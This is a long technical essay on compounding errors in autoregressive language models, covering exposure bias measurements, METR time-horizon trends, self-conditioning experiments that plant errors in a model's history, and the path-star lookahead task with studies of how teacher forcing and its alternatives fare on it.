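Rohatgi and colleagues found practical changes to the loss that keep the squared distance to roughly *H* times the best possible value, apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that no method that minimizes a sum of per-token losses can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than *H*, even with unlimited data.

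That proof is weaker in practice than it sounds. It assumes separate parameters for each position, which transformers don't have. In its example, the best model's squared distance is only 2^−*H*. At 100 tokens this is about 8 × 10^−31, and an error 100 times larger would still be negligible. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether an example with larger errors exists. Their result about the ordinary log loss doesn't depend on such tiny errors.

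The training data contain enough information to avoid the factor of *H*. A method called the ρ-estimator compares candidate models on whole sequences and limits how much any one sequence can affect the comparison. For each candidate, it finds the largest margin by which any rival model outperforms it, then picks the candidate for which this margin is smallest. In the two-model example, it would pick model A. But for a large network, searching over both candidates and rivals is impractical.

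### Whether a faster method could exist

Rohatgi and colleagues also asked whether some quite different algorithm could be both fast and accurate. They studied a simplified class of models in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. For this class they showed that no algorithm that runs in polynomial time can achieve a factor of the form

$$e^{(\log H)^{1-c}}$$

for any constant *c* above zero. Such factors grow more slowly than any power of *H*. The result leaves open a factor such as the square root of *H*. For texts with only two possible tokens, they found an algorithm that learns blocks of *K* tokens at once and reduces the factor to about *H*/*K*, but its cost rises steeply with *K*.

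The impossibility result depends on a cryptographic assumption about the Learning Parities with Noise problem. Each sample in this problem consists of a random set of positions in a secret bit string and a label for whether the string has an odd or even number of ones at those positions. Some of the labels are wrong. The assumption is that no algorithm can distinguish these labels from coin tosses, even with considerably more than polynomial time.

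This assumption is different from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. The refutation therefore does not directly undermine the result, but it could matter indirectly because a noisy-parity problem can be written as a 3-SAT problem. The obvious translation of a *k*-bit secret needs on the order of *k*² variables, since it has to include at least *k* reports that each involve about half the bits. An algorithm that is only slightly faster than exponential in *k*² takes longer than trying all 2^*k* secrets. To break the assumption this way, a 3-SAT algorithm would have to solve problems with *N* variables in fewer than about 2^√*N* steps, which is faster than refuting the hypothesis requires.

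So the computational result still holds if noisy parities are hard. The *ε*²*H* result and the barrier of order *H* use no hardness assumption, and the refutation doesn't affect them.

### The record on long tasks

LeCun's argument also implies that autoregressive models will stay unreliable at long tasks. The best-known measurements to compare this forecast with are METR's 50 percent time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. It reflects the difficulty of the task rather than the number of tokens the model writes, so the comparison with LeCun's formula is loose.

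The horizon has grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

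METR then added longer tasks for a November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for METR's new tasks are estimates.

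The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

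LeCun's formula is consistent with this growth if the error rate keeps falling. Half the outputs succeed at a length of about 0.69/*ε*, so if this horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rate of fatal errors, *ε*, halves in the same time. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens on a task and succeeds half the time makes a fatal error about once every 144,000 tokens. It probably makes smaller errors far more often and repairs most of them. The growth is therefore evidence against the idea that errors set a fixed limit on autoregressive models.

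This evidence is less informative about next-token training alone, because these agents were also trained with reinforcement learning and use tools that show them when something has failed.

There is also evidence against a constant error rate. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30. If failures came at a constant rate per minute of work, the longer tasks would carry about 15 times the risk. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the human time, so success still declines more slowly than a constant rate would predict.

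### Longer tasks in real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have a result that a program can check. Work inside AI companies is messier. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Success without help is less common. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures OpenAI published in November, in which agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

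Agents are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives estimates based on METR's chart that are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived these longer estimates by converting scores on a general index of AI capability, so they are not direct measurements. Also, some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for any agent.

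OpenAI's two figures also fit poorly with a constant failure rate. If agents succeed on 46 percent of three-hour tasks and fail at a constant rate per hour, they should succeed on 80 percent of 52-minute tasks, but OpenAI's figure for 80 percent success is 16 minutes. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks may differ. But this pattern would be expected if some tasks are hard for agents regardless of length, like those on which GPT-5 always failed. Some tasks may be hard because they require judgment. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and by Faisal's account none of the designs was good enough.

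Whether agents can handle very long projects depends largely on whether the work can be divided. Cotra observes that people can rarely split a one-hour task but nearly always split work that takes years, so agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole.

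Dividing a project into pieces and checking each one could make success much more likely. Suppose a project has ten pieces and an agent completes each with probability 0.5. It gets all ten right on the first attempt about once in a thousand projects. If a reliable check follows each piece and the agent can attempt each piece up to five times, it completes the whole project 73 percent of the time. But this assumes that the attempts are independent. If the agent always fails at one of the pieces, as GPT-5 always failed at a third of the two-hour tasks, retrying that piece won't help.

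## Measuring what happens when a model reads its own text

A model's error rate may rise as it generates text because of its own earlier mistakes, because later steps are harder, or because it handles long texts poorly. Researchers have tried to separate these causes since 2015. Their estimates of exposure bias range from about 1 percent to large losses of accuracy, partly because they used very different tasks.

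### What to measure

At any prefix, let *P* be the true next-token probabilities and *Q* the model's. The model's error at that prefix is

$$d(x_{<t})=\sum_{w}P(w\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{P(w\mid x_{<t})}{Q(w\mid x_{<t})}$$

This is the number of nats by which the model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss at that prefix. A perfect predictor scores zero even where the next token is very uncertain, so the measure allows for prefixes that differ in difficulty. The model's ordinary error is the average of *d* over prefixes from real text. Exposure bias is whatever the model's own prefixes add to it:

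$$\text{exposure bias at }t=\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim Q}\,[d]-\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\,[d]$$

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example that uses a different measure of error. Real texts in a two-token language begin with A or B equally often. The model's error is 0.4 after A and zero after B, so its average error on real prefixes is 0.2. But the model starts its own texts with A 90 percent of the time, so its average error on its own prefixes is 0.36. He, Zhang and colleagues doubt that training would produce such a model. Its high error after A suggests that it saw few texts beginning with A during training, so it should rarely begin its own texts with A.

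In practice, nobody knows *P* after a prefix that the model wrote. A real text supplies one example of what follows a real prefix, but there may be no example anywhere of what follows "The dog the". If the true probability of a prefix is zero, the correct continuation is undefined. The next word in the reference text may not fit the model's prefix either. If the reference reads "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the reference's next word is "walk" again.

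### A remedy before a measurement

That last example comes from *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015), which brought the term "exposure bias" into wide use. Ranzato and colleagues expected exposure bias to make errors accumulate quickly, so they built MIXER, which starts with teacher forcing and gradually replaces it with reinforcement learning on the model's own output. MIXER raised scores for overlap with a reference text from 13.0 to 16.2 on headline writing, from 17.7 to 20.7 on translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 on image captioning.

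These gains don't measure exposure bias, because MIXER also rewards the model for the same overlap score that the test uses. When Ranzato and colleagues trained headline-writing models to raise one such score, ROUGE, the models did worse than the teacher-forced model on another, BLEU (5.8 against 8.2). They also tried feeding the model its own predictions while keeping the cross-entropy loss, which did slightly worse than teacher forcing on two of the tasks and no better on the third.

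### Swapping the prefix

Tianxing He and colleagues measured the effect more directly. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it 20 real tokens followed by 20 to 60 more, taken either from the real article or from the model's own continuation. The model then wrote another 20 tokens. If exposure bias were serious, this new text should have been much better after the real prefix. It scored at most about 1 percent better on a range of automatic metrics, and the gap did not widen with longer prefixes.

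Damaged prefixes lowered the score more. Shuffling the words of the real prefix lowered it by 6 to 10 percent, and replacing 30 percent of the prefix's tokens with random ones lowered it by about 10 percent. But the effect shrank as the model generated more text, which He and colleagues call self-recovery.

Because *P* was unavailable, they also used one model to write the training corpus for a smaller one. In this artificial language, the first model's probabilities are correct by definition after any prefix. The smaller model's error was only 0.1 to 2.7 percent higher on its own prefixes than on the first model's, again with no upward trend. On shuffled prefixes it was almost 90 percent higher, so the test could detect a large effect. Human raters found differences of about 1 percent in quality and 3 percent in consistency with the preceding text.

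These results cover short passages of open-ended text, where many continuations are acceptable. Recovery here means returning to fluent prose, which is much easier than noticing and correcting a wrong number. A low exposure bias score also doesn't mean a model is good. He et al. point out that a model that ignored its prefix and picked words by frequency would have no exposure bias.

Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a common claim about teacher forcing. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) write that under teacher forcing "the model never learns to recover from failure", but they don't measure recovery.

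### Translation outside the training domain

Exposure bias may matter more where the model is already weak. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English translation models on medical text and tested them on legal and computing texts, the Koran and film subtitles. Human judges counted hallucinations, meaning translations that were at least partly fluent but had nothing to do with the source. For example, one model translated a verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." Hallucinations made up 1 to 2 percent of translations of medical text and 33 to 35 percent of translations of the other texts.

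Wang and Sennrich then compared the probabilities that the model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On the unfamiliar texts, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally likely. So once the model began a hallucination, its probabilities did little to favor a return to the correct translation, because by then they depended mostly on its own previous words and hardly on the source.

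Further training on the model's own translations reduced hallucinations to between 26 and 29 percent. Like MIXER, this training rewarded overlap with the reference, so it has the same weakness. But scores on medical text did not improve, so the training did not simply make the model a better translator overall. Most hallucinations remained, which suggests that exposure bias explains only some of them.

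### Accumulating error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, studied longer outputs and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, extend 50-token openings of Wikipedia passages to a total length of up to 512 tokens. For *P*, they used a second copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia. They added up the error *d* along the model's own text and compared this sum with the one for real text.

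The excess depended heavily on how the program picked tokens:

| Way of picking tokens | Excess error, percent |
|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps the five most probable partial texts) | 70 |
| Always the most probable token | 61 |
| Sampling in proportion to the probabilities | 39 |
| Sampling with the probabilities made more even | 25 |

The model's one-step error on real text is the same in every row, so these differences must come from the prefixes each method produced. When GPT-2 always chose the most probable token, it often got stuck in loops, repeating the same sentence about a naval blockade.

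Arora and colleagues describe the growth of total error as near-quadratic. The curve has that shape, but the total was at most about 1.7 times what it would have been without accumulation. The quadratic bound allows a factor equal to the number of tokens, which is several hundred here.

They also found that perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss, correlated almost perfectly with error on real prefixes (0.9997) but only weakly with error on the model's own prefixes (0.40). The correlations compare different lengths of text from a single model, so they show that a model with a low loss can still drift, but not whether models with a lower loss drift less.

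The 39 percent for plain sampling is far above the 1 to 3 percent that He and colleagues found. Longer outputs probably explain part of the gap, and the choice of judge may explain more. GPT-2 was trained on general web pages, so after a few sentences of its own text it may have drifted from an encyclopedic style while the judge still assigned that style a higher probability. The judge was also trained with teacher forcing, so nobody knows how reliable its probabilities are after odd prefixes.

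The judge is easier to justify when a small model learns to copy a larger one, because the larger model defines the target. *DistillLens* (2026) uses the measure from Arora and colleagues in this setting. But the larger model may give poor guidance on text it would never have written, a problem that *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) calls "reversed exposure bias".

### Planting errors in the history

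A task with exactly one right answer at each step can be scored without a judge. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple task of this kind. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The prompt supplies both the knowledge and the plan, so any errors are in execution.

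Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Carried-over mistakes don't explain this fall, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong.

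Observing that errors follow errors would not have shown what caused them, since some runs may simply be harder than others. Sinha and colleagues therefore replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes, and measured accuracy at turn 100:

- With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn. This part of the decline comes from the long context.
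- As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own.

Larger models handled the long context much better. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But errors planted in the history still lowered their accuracy, so increasing model size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

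### Why errors might breed errors

Self-conditioning can occur even when a model predicts perfectly. Suppose that 10 percent of the ledgers in the training data come from careless clerks, who get one entry in five wrong, and the rest from careful clerks, who get one in a thousand wrong. A perfect predictor gives the first entry a 2.1 percent chance of being wrong. If that entry is wrong, the clerk is probably careless, and the chance of an error in the next entry rises to 19 percent.

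This predictor has no exposure bias according to the formula, because its predictions match the training text exactly. Its accuracy would still fall after a mistake on a task with right answers. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that accuracy falls because models continue their context in the most likely way. If so, better next-token prediction would not prevent the fall, which fits their finding that it still happens in larger models.

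Some models also copy their own mistakes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. Adding a failed call and its error message to the history made all six more likely to write the same call again. When the program always picked the most probable token, the models repeated the failed call exactly in 19 percent of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the call's presence in the text, regardless of the message that followed.

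Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) found the same pattern in tasks other than sums. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, they tested more than 50 models on tasks with a single correct long answer, including mathematics, code and translation. Altering the models' partial answers let them separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of length. Earlier errors and greater length both made later errors more likely, but the effect of length was bounded. The correctness of the whole preceding answer mattered more than the correctness of the part just before the tested item.

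### What stops it

Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. These models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have led the models to favor correct results over likely continuations. Or the models may have handled each turn independently, because the program deleted their earlier reasoning and they did not refer back to their earlier answers.

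Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add more than 2,100 numbers at once with at least 80 percent accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could add no more than six.

Ordinary Gemma3 models still showed the effect when asked to think step by step. This result is less certain, because planting a wrong answer below correct reasoning makes the history contradict itself. Sinha and colleagues tried to avoid this contradiction by generating the reasoning with a program, and accuracy still fell as errors increased.

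Telling the models to recheck earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window (the maximum amount of text a model can process at once) and accuracy then dropped sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Showing Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns helped considerably. This works for a running total because the last total contains everything the model needs from the past, but it would fail on a task that requires older information. Removing older turns also both shortens the context and reduces the number of errors the model sees, so the improvement alone doesn't show which change mattered. *LEAD* (2026) compared, on other long, simple tasks, shortening the context with isolating each step, and found that isolation contributed more to reliability.

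Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs of AI agents, and judged that 20 to 48 percent of failures on three benchmarks resembled it. These judgments are subjective, and nobody changed the history in these runs, so they don't show that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

### Different failures on trivial steps

A single accuracy figure can hide different problems. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. Serval left the model's own answers in the history and scored the three parts separately.

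In 20 runs the counter never failed, and mistakes in processing the current record stayed at about 0.4 percent per step. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19 percent per step before step 200 to 1.1 percent after it. In these late errors, the model either missed a repeat of a code it had last seen at least 150 steps earlier or reported a new code as a repeat. When the code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed no more repeats late in the run than early.

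This looks like a memory problem. To check whether self-conditioning could explain it, Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind. Recognition errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. The counts are small, but self-conditioning can't explain an error in a run that had no earlier errors.

When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, but processing of the current record did not clearly change. Both parts of the task faced the same extra text, so context length doesn't have a uniform effect.

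In another experiment, Serval raised one of the model's counter values by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value and never corrected it. A reminder of the true count before every message fixed the counter within two steps. When irrelevant text preceded every record, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder, in 19 of 20 with neutral text of the same length instead, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable.

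Continuing a count from a wrong value is different from self-conditioning. Each later step correctly adds one, so the model makes no new mistakes under the scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues, even though every later count is wrong. This is just as bad for a user who needs the final count.

### A procedure for testers

These experiments suggest a test that separates exposure bias from the effects of a long context:

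1. Choose a task in which every step has one right answer, given the state before it. Single steps should be easy enough that the model almost always gets them right.
2. Pick one late step, such as step 100, and prepare several hundred sets of inputs.
3. For each set, test the same step after four histories: a short correct one, a long correct one, the model's own and a long one with planted errors. Repeat the last with different shares of errors, for example 10, 25 and 50 percent.
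4. Keep the instructions, the format, the sampling settings and the inputs to the tested step the same. The three long histories should also have the same length.
5. Score the step from the state shown in the history, and record separately whether the final result is right. The first score detects new errors, while the second includes inherited ones.

The table shows how to read the results, with invented accuracies at the tested step.

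| History | Exposure bias only | Long context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Long, correct | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Long, the model's own | 91% | 90% | 82% |
| Long, half the answers wrong | 75% | 90% | 66% |

The drop from the first row to the second measures the effect of length. The drop from the second to the third measures exposure bias in the practical sense, a loss of accuracy caused by the model's own text. If accuracy falls steadily as the share of planted errors rises, errors are the likely cause. If planted errors make no difference but the model still does worse after its own history, the cause is something else about its text, perhaps its wording.

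Small samples can easily mislead. If the runs are independent, the difference between 95 and 90 percent accuracy has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points with 100 runs per condition and 1.2 points with 1,000.

The test shows whether a finished model's own errors affect it, but not whether teacher forcing causes this. To find the cause, a developer would need to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, with reasoning off and then on. Steps in open-ended text have no single right answer, so the closest equivalent there is the artificial language of He and colleagues, which requires training a model from scratch.

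Testing agents requires another precaution because their mistakes also change files and databases. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had saved a wrong value and let another model take over. When the history falsely showed the right value as saved, the new model got 44 percent of the next targets right, compared with 50 percent with the original history. A truthful note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised the figure to 66 percent, from 51 percent with an empty note. A tester who corrects an agent's history therefore also needs to correct the files and databases, or the test will measure the effect of a false record.

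## Testing whether a model can choose a first step that depends on the last

In a lookahead task, where the first token of the answer depends on a later one, a model can also fail at that first token, before it has made any mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a path-finding task to show this, and the models they trained on it with teacher forcing did no better than chance. Other researchers have since trained models to solve the task with standard next-token prediction, and they disagree about what the original failure implies for ordinary text.

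### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a start node and several arms, which are paths that leave the start and never meet again. The model receives a shuffled list of the graph's edges, the start, and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write the path from the start to the goal. Here is a small graph with two arms:

- 7 → 3 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8

The prompt might list the edges as 9–4, 7–5, 1–8, 7–3, 5–1, 3–9, followed by the start (7) and the goal (8). The correct answer is 7 5 1 8.

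The only difficult token is 5. The start has edges to both 3 and 5, but those edges don't show which arm leads to 8. The easiest method is to work backwards. Only 1 leads to 8, and only 5 leads to 1, so the path must begin with 5. The node numbers are randomized for each graph, so a model can't memorize the answer and has to learn a method.

### How teacher forcing gives most of the answer away

Because teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens, the model can predict most of the answer without any search.

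| Correct answer so far | Next token | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 7 | Copy the start from the prompt |
| 7 | 5 | Trace the path back from 8 |
| 7 5 | 1 | Find the edge that leaves 5 |
| 7 5 1 | 8 | Find the edge that leaves 1 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the single-edge lookup a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Here the cues are the correct answer tokens. Transformers learn the lookup easily because they only have to find the previous token in the edge list and copy the one after it. The lookup gives the right token on every training graph, so adding more graphs doesn't discourage it.

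Once the model has learned the cheat, its losses on 1 and 8 are close to zero, so only the loss on 5 still pushes it towards learning to search. A model that guesses between two arms has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on that token.

When the model generates its own answer, it guesses the first step and then applies the cheat. If it guesses 3, it continues with 9 and 4, which is a valid path but ends in the wrong place.

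### Why a single token teaches so little

In principle the loss on 5 could teach the whole method, since nothing short of a search predicts that token reliably. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that learning from it is extremely hard. To trace a path back from the goal, the network has to carry out a chain of operations, each of which uses the result of the one before. Suppose that it could use any of a set *C* of candidate operations at each step, such as "find this node in the edge list and output the token *k* places before it", with different values of *k*. A chain of *l* steps then allows

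$$|C|^l$$

combinations. With ten candidates and four steps, there are 10,000 combinations, of which one is correct.

The loss is also all-or-nothing. If any operation in the chain is wrong, the chain ends at an unrelated node, and the network predicts the first step no better than chance. A network with three of the four operations right has the same loss as one with none right, so gradient descent can't build on partial progress. In the worst case, learning amounts to trying combinations of operations until one works.

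This argument depends on several assumptions, most of which Bachmann and Nagarajan list themselves:

- A single wrong operation changes the predicted node completely.
- Earlier training has not already favoured the right operations. A model that has seen worked examples of path-finding might learn the task quickly.
- The model has no tendency to repeat one operation. Every step in this task is actually the same, so a model that tried only repeated operations would have |*C*| possibilities to search, or ten in the example.
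- The paths are not very short, and the training set is not so large relative to the graph that the model can memorize every arrangement of edges.

Bachmann and Nagarajan describe their case as conceptual and empirical, without a formal proof. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how hard the task is for gradient descent in practice.

### The original experiments

The experiments used three models. GPT-Mini, a small transformer, and Mamba, a recurrent network, started from random parameters, while GPT-2 large was pretrained. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node labels drawn from 100 possible numbers, and was then tested on new graphs of the same shape. Some runs went through the training data up to 500 times, in case the models learned the method late.

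All three models fitted the training data for graphs with up to ten arms, but on new graphs they found the right path about as often as random guessing, which succeeds 1/*d* of the time with *d* arms. GPT-Mini, for example, scored 49.8 percent with two arms, 19.1 percent with five and 8.1 percent with ten.

To check for the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave each model a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as its first step. In the small example, this could mean starting the model's path with "7 3" even though the goal is 8. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed the arm they were put on at least 95 percent of the time. With 20 arms, most of the models could not even fit the training data.

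When GPT-Mini received the correct first step, it completed even 40-node paths with few mistakes, so compounding error contributed almost nothing to this failure.

Another experiment trained GPT-2 large to predict only the first step, leaving out the rest of the path. This removes the cheat, but accuracy stayed at chance (50.2 percent with two arms), so the model doesn't seem able to learn the first step from that step alone. The later steps might have helped, but the cheat lets the model predict them without learning how to choose the first.

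### Hiding the answer or reversing it

Bachmann and Nagarajan then changed the training in two ways. The first, teacherless training, replaces the answer tokens in the model's input with identical placeholders, so the model has to predict 5, 1 and 8 from the prompt alone. It can no longer find 1 by looking up the edge from 5, but it can work backward, finding 1 as the node that leads to 8 and then 5 as the node that leads to 1. After training, the model still receives placeholders instead of its own earlier answer tokens when it generates an answer.

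Reversed training keeps teacher forcing but has the model write the path from the goal to the start, as 8 1 5 7. At each step, the model then only has to look up a single edge, with no choice to make.

The table gives the percentage of new graphs that GPT-2 large solved after each kind of training. The node counts include the start.

| Arms | Nodes per path | Ordinary | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
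| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Teacherless training either worked almost perfectly or failed completely. When it failed, the model usually couldn't fit even the training graphs. Of the models trained from scratch, GPT-Mini learned only the smallest graph this way and Mamba learned none. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), an earlier analysis of the task, also notes that the method did not work consistently.

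The runs where teacherless training succeeded provide good evidence about the cause. In a run with five arms, accuracy rose earlier on the tokens near the goal than on the first step, as expected if the model was learning to work backwards. The later tokens can help a model learn the first one, provided that the model can't predict them using an easier rule.

Reversal worked for all three models on every shape with up to ten arms. But this requires knowing in advance which order makes the problem easy, and for most writing no such order is known. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite work in which reversing ordinary text made it harder for models to predict.

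The path-star task has since become a common test for training methods meant to make models plan further ahead. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) uses it to test multi-token prediction, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses it to test the prediction of future internal states.

### Learning the task with teacher forcing after all

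Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found that ordinary teacher forcing can also work if the training examples are changed slightly. The experiments used small eight-layer transformers, each trained from scratch on 100 million examples. Frydenlund generated new graphs throughout training to prevent overfitting, used only as many labels as the graph had nodes, and put the start and goal before the edge list. With these adjustments alone, the models still failed on the original task, even with graphs of only nine nodes.

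Frydenlund repeated each experiment with five random seeds and counted a run as a success if the model wrote more than 95 percent of paths correctly. Several further changes, each used separately, then produced successful runs on small graphs:

- **Masked tokens.** Training hides some of the answer tokens in the model's input or replaces them with random nodes. If the input hides 5, the model can't predict 1 by looking up an edge from 5.
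- **Varied path lengths.** Training mixes graphs with shorter and longer arms.
- **Varied targets.** The prompt identifies the correct arm by any node on it, and not always by the last one.
- **Tree-shaped graphs.** Some nodes on the way to the goal have a side branch, which the model has to write out before it continues towards the goal. If 5 also leads to 6, the answer becomes 7 5 6 1 8. After 5, the model has to work out that 1 leads to the goal and 6 doesn't. Frydenlund tested these models on ordinary path-star graphs.

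Frydenlund's explanation is subtask decomposition, meaning that each change adds easier versions of the same problem. In the small graph, finding 5 from the goal 8 takes two steps back, but only one if the prompt names 1 instead of 8. A model can learn to take one step back and then extend this to two, so it doesn't have to discover the whole chain at once. With ten candidate operations at each of four steps, learning one step at a time means trying at most 40 operations instead of 10,000 combinations.

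For tree-shaped graphs, success depended on allowing at most two branches at each split. Training mostly failed on trees with more branches per split, perhaps because the targets gave equal probability to several branches, which is close to the guessing that the training was meant to prevent. Varying the number of arms didn't seem to help. With a fixed set of training graphs, 100 labels and the question after the graph, as in the original experiments, training with varied targets succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs.

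Frydenlund concludes that the Clever Hans cheat is not the critical obstacle, because models trained with varied lengths and varied targets learn the task even though the cheat is still available. This is consistent with the earlier result that GPT-2 large failed when trained on the first step alone, where the cheat was unavailable. On both accounts, the model gets too little help with the intermediate steps. They differ mainly on whether realistic training data would supply that help.

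### Is the hard part planning?

Frydenlund also doubts that the task measures planning. In one set of experiments, the models first had to write a list pairing each arm's first node with its last (3 with 4 and 5 with 8 in the small graph). With this list, the correct first step is easy to find. Only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. The models learned which nodes belonged in the list and how to sort them, but they couldn't match an arm's first node to its last, even though following an arm involves no choice.

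So the hard part seems to be following a chain of edges internally, without writing down the nodes in between. The order of the edges in the prompt also matters. When each arm's edges appeared in order from the start outwards, mixed with edges from other arms, the models could learn small graphs with no other change. If 5–1 comes before 1–8, a transformer can work out as it reads that 1, and then 8, belongs to 5's arm. If 1–8 comes first, the causal mask keeps the position that holds 8 from drawing on the later edge, and the model needs another way to connect the two edges.

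A model that fails this task has failed to look ahead, since the first step depends on a later one. But the cause may be difficulty with long chains of internal lookups more than a general inability to weigh future consequences.

Frydenlund's experiments covered graphs with two to five arms and up to 15 nodes per path, and every method stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous. Success on small graphs is enough to refute the claim that next-token prediction can't learn the task, as Frydenlund argues, but it doesn't show that the same training would work for problems that need many steps of lookahead.

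### More data and a loss on the whole text

Another way to make the task learnable is to train on far more graphs, and on the prompt as well as the answer. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained left-to-right transformers with the same depth and width as GPT-Mini on up to 50 million different graphs, 250 times as many as in the original experiments. They computed the loss on every token, including the edge list. The models then exceeded 95 percent accuracy on most graph shapes, but for some shapes even 50 million graphs were not enough.

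When only the answer counted towards the loss, the same models failed to learn the task from 50 million graphs. Training on Frydenlund's unmodified task also failed with 100 million, so more data doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Trainin and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the edge list forces the model to represent the graph's structure, but they leave the exact mechanism open.

In the original experiments, the loss excluded the prompt, as is normal in supervised fine-tuning but not in pretraining. A developer fine-tuning a model on a lookahead task could try including the prompt in the loss, which takes very little extra compute.

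Accuracy rose in two jumps with a long plateau between them. Trainin and colleagues think the models learned single-edge lookups at the first jump and the full lookahead at the second. Larger models reached the second jump sooner. During the plateau, a model that will eventually learn the task looks the same as one that never will. The plateau resembles the long periods when the loss on some individual tokens stayed level before suddenly dropping.

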